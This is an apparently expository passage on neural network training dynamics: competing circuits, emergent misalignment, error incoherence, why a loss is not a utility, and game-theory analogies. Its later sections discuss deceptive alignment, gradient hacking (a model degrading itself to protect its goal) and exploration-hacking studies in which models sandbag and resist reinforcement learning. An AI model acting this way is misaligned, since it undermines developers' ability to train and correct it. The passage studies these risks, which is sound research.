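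These swings are consistent with the result that gradient flow on a single loss cannot cycle, because that loss does not include accuracy on new sentences. When two circuits are nearly balanced, a tiny change in $w_G/w_M$ can reverse the answers to many new inputs at once while barely affecting the training examples. The finite steps and random batches of real training are enough to cause such changes. If this explanation is right, the gap between the logits of the two candidate answers should be small during the swings. Qin and colleagues studied only behavior, so they did not test whether two circuits were close to balance.

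Some networks in their experiments were also stable without following a general rule. When the copied statements had fewer than five different sentence structures, networks applied the hierarchical rule to structures like those they had seen but scored at chance, about 25 percent, on very different ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and with at least 50 the networks settled on one rule. So a steady score over time is weak evidence that a network treats all situations alike.

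### Two clusters of language models

Larger language models trained with different random seeds can also fall into clusters. Training many of these models from scratch is too expensive, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, randomized the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

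With 10 percent MMLU questions, the networks with half a billion parameters formed two clusters. Those in one cluster scored near 0 percent because they had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form. Those in the other scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the loss, so it was not just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most networks were in the lower cluster, and above 20 percent, none were.

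A model with 1.5 billion parameters had no lower cluster at 10 percent, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the skill more reliably. But that model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two, so longer training may explain some of the difference. With so few passes, the networks in the lower cluster might have been still learning slowly, not stuck in another equilibrium. The team suggests that skills compete for limited capacity in small models, but they measured behavior and did not look for the competing circuits.

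Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar effect of size on the probabilities that language models give to the next word. Models trained from different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Convergence was also faster for frequent words than for rare ones. These averages are weak evidence about rare situations, because two models can agree on nearly every word and still follow different rules in those situations.

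### Narrow and general misalignment

Language model safety offers a case where the more general solution is unwanted. A well-behaved model fine-tuned on examples of reckless financial advice could fit them by giving bad advice only about money or by becoming harmful in general. Models often become broadly harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first noticed it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same effect.

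Soligo, Turner and colleagues treat this as a choice between two solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Using measures of efficiency and stability, they found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to a summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The general solution may be more efficient because it only has to represent what harmful advice is, while a narrow solution also has to represent whether a question is about money. If so, the efficiency explanation of grokking applies here too, except that here generalizing is the problem. But a less efficient solution can still be a local minimum, as the memorizing state is at depth 4, so the finding does not settle whether fine-tuning could converge to a narrow solution.

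Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched for such an alternative. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using many schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better-aligned answers to general questions than the other. The best such run led by as much as 19 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but the lead shrank to between 1 and 4 points with 200 or more, so the apparent alternatives were mostly sampling error.

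This suggests that selection is reliable in this setting and that ordinary training leads to broad misalignment whatever the schedule. There could still be more than one minimum, because all the runs started from the same model and used the same data, so they could have missed a narrow solution with a small or distant basin. The team also notes that the runs may have reached different minima that all produce misalignment. Changing the loss, rather than the schedule, could lead to a different result. For example, a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on unrelated questions would add to the loss of the general solution, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

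Researchers dispute whether there is a single general solution. In earlier work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared models made misaligned by different datasets. In each model they calculated a misalignment direction, a pattern of internal activity that makes answers more harmful when added and less harmful when removed. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This similarity is evidence about internal mechanisms, but a direction can influence behavior without being a complete circuit.

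*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that this similarity depends on the choice of datasets. In one model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned. The form of the training data also mattered, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

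They also measured how misalignment varies with the input. For 822 user prompts, they calculated the distance between the original model's internal activity on each prompt and its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. A mechanism that had taken over completely would produce harmful answers at any distance, so this pattern better fits the second row of the table, where old and new behavior are both present and the balance between them depends on the input.

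The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where the relation was strongest. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for the same answers change substantially with the judge and the threshold. It also describes the reason for such broad generalization as unresolved.

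### Errors that a second attempt would fix

All the networks compared so far differed in their training or received different inputs. A single language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it draws each word at random from the probabilities it has calculated. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this randomness to study whether models fail systematically or erratically. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

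$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its average answer is right.

For tests that a program either passes or fails, this has a simple meaning. If a model's programs pass a test in a fraction $p$ of attempts, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the incoherence is

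$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

For a set of tests, incoherence is the chance that a second attempt passes a test that the first attempt failed. A model that passes a test 99 times out of 100 has an incoherence of 0.99 on it, so high incoherence can be a sign of competence.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from 2025 reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Because such questions are also harder, the team compared long and short attempts at the same question, and found that the longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though these results were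 quite noisy.

They conclude that advanced models are more likely to fail inconsistently than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. However, their tasks had well-specified targets, and they expect systematic error to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. They also studied only behavior and did not test what causes the incoherence, so their results do not show whether circuits compete.

Error incoherence also does not measure consistency across situations. A network might always use a correct rule on short sums and a faulty shortcut on long ones. It would make the same mistake each time it saw the same long sum, so its error incoherence would be zero, even though no single mechanism produces all its answers. A network with only one circuit can still be incoherent if that circuit gives two answers nearly equal probability.

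Coexisting circuits could still produce some of this randomness. Where $w_G\,a(x)$ and $w_M\,b(x)$ are almost equal, the two answers have similar logits, so sampling sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Removing either circuit would directly test whether this competition contributes to error incoherence. If it does, the removal should make answers to those questions much more consistent, but have little effect on consistency where one term is much larger than the other.

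### A loss function is not a utility function

Training minimizes a single function, but this may not mean that the trained model acts as if it had a single utility function. A chooser has a utility function if each outcome can be given a number so that the chooser always picks the available outcome with the highest number. Such a chooser cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

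The inference is mistaken because the potential, $-L(\theta)$, ranks parameter settings, while a utility function ranks outcomes in the world. After training, the parameters are fixed, and the model's choices come from whatever circuits those parameters contain. The loss shaped these choices only through the training examples and the weight penalty, and it doesn't require choices in other situations to be consistent with one another.

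A model with four parameters shows how they can fail to. It chooses between pairs of options and has two circuits. A ranking circuit gives the options scores $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$ and favors the higher one. A circle circuit of strength $r$ places the options on a circle and favors A over B, B over C and C over A, each by $2r$. Their outputs add, so the margins in favor of the first option in each pair are

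$$z_{AB}=u_A-u_B+2r,\qquad z_{BC}=u_B-u_C+2r,\qquad z_{CA}=u_C-u_A+2r$$

The training data contains two facts, that A is better than B and that B is better than C. With weight decay of 0.01, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-z_{AB}})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-z_{BC}})+0.005\,(u_A^2+u_B^2+u_C^2+r^2)$$

This function is convex and has exactly one minimum, at $u_A=0.51$, $u_B=0$, $u_C=-0.51$ and $r=2.03$. The margins there are 4.58 for both training pairs and 3.05 for C over A, so the model picks A over B and B over C with 99 percent probability, and C over A with 95 percent probability. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them, even though the model has fully minimized its loss and every seed leads to the same result.

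The ranking circuit alone could have fitted the training pairs just as well, but with nine times the weight penalty. If the circle circuit contributed only $r/2$ instead of $2r$, the minimum would favor A over C, and the same training pairs would produce a consistent ranking. The relative efficiency of the circuits therefore determines whether this model produces a consistent ranking or a cycle. Adding the third pair to the training data would also remove the cycle, if weight decay is not too strong.

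A utility function always exists if outcomes are described in enough detail, but it then no longer predicts choices that nobody has observed, which was the reason for wanting one. For example, "C when the alternative was A" could count as a different outcome from "C when the alternative was B". Any behavior, including random behavior, then maximizes a utility function that gives the value 1 to whatever the model does and 0 to everything else.

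Reinforcement learning, which trains models on rewards, partly closes the gap. Rewards rank outcomes, but training adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward in the situations that occur during training. If A, B and C earned rewards of 2, 1 and 0 but A and C never appeared together, the four-parameter model could learn the same cycle.

Hägele and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They point out that among all systems that change over time, those that optimize a fixed function are extremely rare, so we should not expect a language model to be one without considerable effort. This argument is weakened by the fact that training does not pick systems at random. Some efficient circuits may well rank outcomes consistently, but this has to be established for each task.

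Transformers trained on rankings show both results. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to say which of two pictures ranked higher in an ordered list of seven, in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. Training covered only neighbors in the list, such as A and B or B and C. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the networks also ranked pictures further apart, and were more accurate the greater the distance. They had arranged the pairs along something like a number line.

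Other networks received a new order in every sequence and had to work it out from the neighboring pairs shown there. They answered perfectly about neighbors but showed no transitive inference about other pairs, apart from an advantage on pairs that included the first or last picture. Geerts and colleagues found induction heads in these networks and confirmed, by switching heads off, that the answers depended on this match-and-copy circuit. The circuit looks up the matching pair, so it has nothing to retrieve when the pair is new. These networks had no ranking that extended beyond the pairs they were shown, which is different from having a cyclical one. When the team included distant pairs in the training questions, networks of the same design learned to rank them.

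A model can also learn a ranking and an exception to it. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyzed kernel ridge regression, a simple learning method, on ordered items with one pair that contradicts the order. Like the four-parameter model, this method has a single minimum, and whether it extends the ranking correctly depends on how the items are represented. They also fine-tuned language models on such data. The models extended the ranking to new pairs but made the systematic mistakes that the theory predicts. These mistakes are predictable but inconsistent with the ranking, and they arise in a method that minimizes one function.

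## What players have that circuits lack

The definition of a game requires only players, strategies and payoffs, but many of game theory's best-known results assume more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a branch of the field that starts from what the players know and believe about each other. It also lists a standard assumption called perfect recall, which means that players remember all their own past moves.

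### Beliefs, plans and survival

A hunter in the stag hunt has to guess what the partner will do. Gradient descent makes no such guess for a circuit, because it calculates each update from the actual weights of every other part of the network. Suppose two parts of a network have strengths $x$ and $y$, their output is $xy$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-xy)^2$. The push on $x$ is then

$$y\,(1-xy)$$

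The current value of $y$ takes the place of a hunter's belief. Risk dominance, which began as an idea about choosing under uncertainty, therefore applies to circuits only through the size of basins of attraction.

The formula also leaves out foresight. If $x$ and $y$ are both 0.1, the push on $x$ is 0.099. It would be 0.9 if $y$ were 1. Even if $y$ is growing quickly and will reach 1 a few hundred steps later, the current push on $x$ is still 0.099. A player that could plan would strengthen $x$ early in preparation for that growth.

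Commitment means giving up some of one's later options, as a hunter does by leaving the hare traps at home. A circuit cannot do this, because training can change all of its weights at every step. The second layer did stay fixed in the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, but only because the researchers had frozen it. Circuits also cannot influence each other through threats. A threat works if the other side expects it to be carried out and changes its behavior to avoid that. The update to one circuit contains no term for what another circuit would do in response, so a threat cannot change that update.

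A circuit has no interest in its own survival. Training adjusts its weights according to their effect on the total loss, which has no term for whether the circuit continues to exist. Surviving circuits can look tenacious because training has already removed the ones that were easy to remove. Without weight decay, a circuit that does nothing useful can also last indefinitely, because nothing pushes its weights toward zero.

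### Why a circuit cannot punish

Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation that would collapse in a single meeting. Take two gas stations that each earn 10 a week when both charge a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns 18 that week, but the other then cuts its price for good, and both earn 2 a week from then on. Let $\delta$ be how much a station values next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if

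$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;18+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 1/2. A family of results called the folk theorems generalizes this. If players are patient enough, repetition can support almost any division of payoffs that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose.

The arrangement depends on a record of what the other station did, a response that depends on that record, and concern for later profits. Plain gradient descent provides none of these. Each update depends only on the current weights and the data, so two training runs that reach the same weights by different routes continue identically if they use the same data from then on. The weights do carry traces of the past, such as a memorizing circuit. But a record helps with enforcement only if a player can choose how to respond to it, and here the response is always a step down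 the current slope of the loss. Two circuits can't agree that one will hold back now in return for a favor later. Punishment would also be pointless under a common loss, because anything one circuit did to raise the other's loss would raise its own by the same amount.

Game theorists have also studied players with poor memories. In the absent-minded driver's problem, a driver wants to leave the highway at the second exit (worth 4), not the first (worth 0), and gets 1 for missing both. The driver can't tell the exits apart, and so can't plan to turn only at the second. Without tossing a coin, the driver can do no better than to drive past both and get 1. A circuit under gradient descent is even more limited. It makes no plans, and it can't follow a rule such as "shrink if the other circuit grew last week", because the update doesn't distinguish between histories.

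### What momentum stores

Most optimizers do keep some history. With momentum, each step follows a weighted sum of past gradients:

$$\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n-h\sum_{k=0}^{n}\beta^k\,\nabla L(\theta_{n-k})$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\beta$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.9, a gradient from 10 steps ago has 35 percent of its original weight, and one from 100 steps ago has about 0.003 percent. The contest between circuits in the network of Nanda and colleagues lasted thousands of epochs.

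Making the stored gradients fade more slowly would not help, because their sum doesn't record which circuit did what, and different histories can produce the same sum. The optimizer always adds the stored gradients to the step in the same way, so there is no choice between rewarding and retaliating.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, make this precise for training on a fixed loss. They prove that if the step size is small enough, momentum is drawn exponentially fast into a pattern in which it is exactly plain gradient descent on a slightly different loss. To a first approximation, that loss is

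$$\tilde L=L+\frac{h\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

and the effective step size is $h/(1-\beta)$, or ten times $h$ when $\beta$ is 0.9. So the memory turns into a penalty on steep places. Training is still a potential game, with $-\tilde L$ as the potential. With random batches, the modified loss changes from step to step.

The penalty even has the opposite sign from the one foresight would produce. A player that looked one plain gradient step ahead would judge a point by the loss after that step, roughly $L-h\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, and would prefer steep places, where the next step lowers the loss more. Momentum can still affect selection, since changing the loss can move the borders between basins. With larger steps, momentum may also carry a network over a small bump, as it does a rolling ball.

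The optimizer AdamW also keeps a fading average of squared gradients. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025), also by Cattaneo and Shigida, covers this case by replacing all the past weights in the update with the current ones and adding a correction that depends on the current weights. AdamW's memory can therefore be removed too, to a good approximation.

### Evolution needs no reasoning

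None of this disqualifies circuits as players, because evolutionary game theory doesn't require players to reason. Its oldest example is the sex ratio, which R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 without assuming that animals calculate anything. In a population with more females than males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents that tend to produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons become more common until the advantage disappears at about equal numbers.

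The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that strong assumptions about rationality fail even for people, who in experiments sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Since evolutionary game theory still explains a good deal of insect and animal behavior, rationality may be less central to games than economists once thought. The theory replaces the notion of a player with that of a strategy, according to SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, and so leaves out what a player knows.

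This reply preserves much of the comparison. Local equilibria, basins of attraction and potential games all make sense for units that only respond to a slope, but results that depend on punishment, reputation or bargaining don't apply to them.

Evolutionary results don't automatically apply to circuits either, because they depend on how strategies spread. In one example, rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, a copy of paper that always earns slightly less than paper. If players imitate others who did better, the copy dies out whenever all four options are present at the start. If players instead follow another plausible rule and switch to any option that currently earns more than their own, the population can cycle forever with the copy still in use. Gradient flow on a single loss rules out such cycles, but an inferior circuit can persist for other reasons, such as the absence of weight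 decay.

### Credit for a gene and credit for a circuit

Natural selection acts on separate organisms that reproduce at different rates. A gene spreads if its copies leave more copies, and it shares the fate of the other genes in the same body. Circuits don't reproduce and are parts of a single network. Backpropagation calculates the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the loss, including its effects through later layers.

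*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a blog essay by Beren Millidge that the AI company Conjecture reposted, explains why this matters. A genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution, tries whole changes and keeps those that help overall. If one part of a change lowers the loss by 3 and another raises it by 1, both survive. Millidge says this allows trade between subnetworks. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, so it can strengthen the useful part and weaken the harmful one in the same step. It can't fully separate the parts where they share weights, as circuits often do.

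Biology also has genes that spread even though they harm the organism. Normally, each of an animal's two variants of a gene ends up in half of its sperm or eggs. Some variants get into more than half, for example by disabling sperm that don't carry them, which biologists call meiotic drive. If a rare variant gets into 90 percent of its carriers' sperm and eggs, but carriers have 20 percent fewer offspring, the number of copies still grows by a factor of $2\times0.9\times0.8=1.44$ per generation.

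Under gradient flow, a circuit can't do this. The loss falls at the rate $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, and if each circuit has its own block of weights, this rate is a sum of one squared term per circuit. No term can be negative, so no circuit's own change contributes to raising the loss. Unlike a cheating gene, which can succeed without improving the organism's fitness, a circuit can succeed only by lowering the loss. Finite steps and random batches allow brief exceptions. A memorizing circuit gives wrong answers to unseen sums, but it isn't an exception, because it lowers the loss on the training examples.

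### When the model knows about its training

A trained model might itself acquire the capacities that circuits lack. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this could happen because, when inputs vary widely, a model may do better by searching for a good answer than by storing one for every situation. The goal of that search only has to agree with the training loss on the training data, so it may differ elsewhere. A model that had its own goal and understood that it was being trained could act as if it shared the developers' goal so that training wouldn't change its own, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

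In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) uses the term for a deceptively aligned model deliberately acting so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way. Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, defines it as a model influencing its later updates by using knowledge about the possible courses of its training that the training algorithm doesn't use.

A model might be able to influence its own training because its loss depends on its outputs, which depend on what it computes. The loss surface is fixed, but if the model reasons about training, that reasoning helps determine the slope at its current position. Hubinger argues that the model wouldn't need to create a new minimum, only a ridge that turns the gradient. For example, it might perform badly whenever its goal changed, so that changing the goal would raise the loss. Ngo adds that this influence would matter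 even if it lasted only until deployment, or until the model was capable enough to misbehave in other ways.

Hubinger's example depends on changing the goal while every other parameter stays fixed. In game terms, the goal is then a best reply to the rest of the network, but this protects it less than it seems to. At the saddle of $x^2+y^2-3xy$, each player was making its best reply, yet changing both variables together still lowered the loss. Gradient descent would likewise change the goal and the mechanism protecting it in the same step. If that mechanism never affected an answer, reducing the prediction error would do nothing to preserve it, and weight decay would shrink it.

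Millidge makes a broader version of this objection. Training updates every parameter connected to the loss, including those that would carry out gradient hacking. The updates don't depend on past favors, so the model can't bargain by accepting a higher loss now for a lower one later. They also depend only on the local slope, so a threat of disaster a short distance away in parameter space has no effect until the network gets there, and training then removes the cause. Millidge concludes that gradient hacking is probably impossible under ideal gradient descent on fixed data, but notes that real training differs from this ideal in several ways.

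Ngo argues that gradient hacking is possible, but he has doubts too. He suspects that a model could steer toward or away from existing local minima but not create new ones, and such minima are probably rare in networks with so many parameters. Without them, he expects gradient descent to eventually change the parameters behind the hacking. He also questions whether gradient hacking is a natural category, since his definition would include a person who thinks hard about their goals, knowing that this will change them.

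Attempts to build an example by hand have not settled the matter. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a long discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. In a comment on Hubinger's post, one researcher described training a digit classifier to make one fixed mistake while keeping the gradients that would correct it near zero. Further training on correct labels removed the mistake, though the researcher had not tried very hard to preserve it. These failures are weak evidence because none of the models could reason about training.

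### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The objections are weaker when a model's outputs determine what it will be trained on. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers or actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An action the model never tries can't be rewarded. Replicator dynamics have the same limitation, because a strategy absent from the population can't spread by imitation.

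Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied models that exploit this dependence. They define exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. Unlike in gradient hacking, the model changes the data behind the updates and leaves the loss surface alone. One common training method compares several attempts at the same task, and if they all earn the same reward, the comparison favors none of them.

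The team fine-tuned language models to underperform deliberately on selected tasks in biosecurity or AI research, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the hidden ability. Some of the models resisted this training while maintaining their performance on related tasks. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can fail to remove such a strategy, but not that one would arise unprompted, because the researchers had trained it into the models. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or only their actions could detect the behavior, and adding noise to the weights could also reveal it. Training on examples of good answers quickly restored the ability.

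Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models that had no such fine-tuning. When these models had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back. They did so more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when the instructions stated it. The team found that the models were limited mainly by a low tendency to act on such plans, rather than an inability to form them. A model that reasons this way is much closer to a game theorist's player than anything in modular addition, but it is still some way from being able to steer a training run.

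The strategist in all these cases is the model's policy, the overall rule that maps its inputs to its actions. Jang and colleagues' requirements for exploration hacking start with awareness of being in training and end with keeping up the strategy throughout. A circuit that memorizes sums modulo 113 doesn't meet even the first, because it receives two symbols that contain no information about weight decay, the optimizer or a rival circuit. A policy that did meet the requirements would need many circuits working together, and its opponent would be the developers or their training process. Evidence of gradient hacking would therefore not show that circuits are strategic players.

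### Four descriptions of the same events

Researchers describe the rise and fall of circuits as a game, ecology, a race or movement on a loss surface. In principle, the loss surface, starting point, data order and update rule together determine everything that happens in training. The other descriptions omit most of this detail and name the parts that matter, so each makes different predictions easy to derive.

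| Description | What it adds to the predictions | Wrong inference it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Freezing or changing one part alters which change in another part lowers the loss most | Circuits plan, bargain or punish; a state that is stable for each player is stable for the network |
| Ecology | The number of surviving circuits depends on how much error is left to reduce and on the cost of weight decay | Each circuit reproduces and has its own fitness; a circuit that has died out cannot return |
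| Race | Starting strengths and learning speeds are enough to give the order of appearance, and deleting one circuit leaves the early growth of the others unchanged | The first circuit to form keeps control |
| Loss surface | Training can come to rest at the same points however one divides the network, and higher barriers take longer to cross | Training ends at the lowest minimum; each valley contains a single mechanism |

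The usual Lotka-Volterra equations imply that an extinct competitor cannot return, but frequencies in Ding and colleagues' networks grew back from zero. The game description can also mislead because whether a circuit counts as selfish or generous depends on a payoff that the analyst has chosen.

We need several of these descriptions to explain the network that Singh and colleagues studied. The race description explains why in-context learning, which was faster to learn, came first. The game description explains why a second layer shaped by the hybrid's data could help in-context learning develop. The later shift from in-context learning to the hybrid is easiest to explain with the loss surface, since the team's toy model has a downhill path from one to the other.
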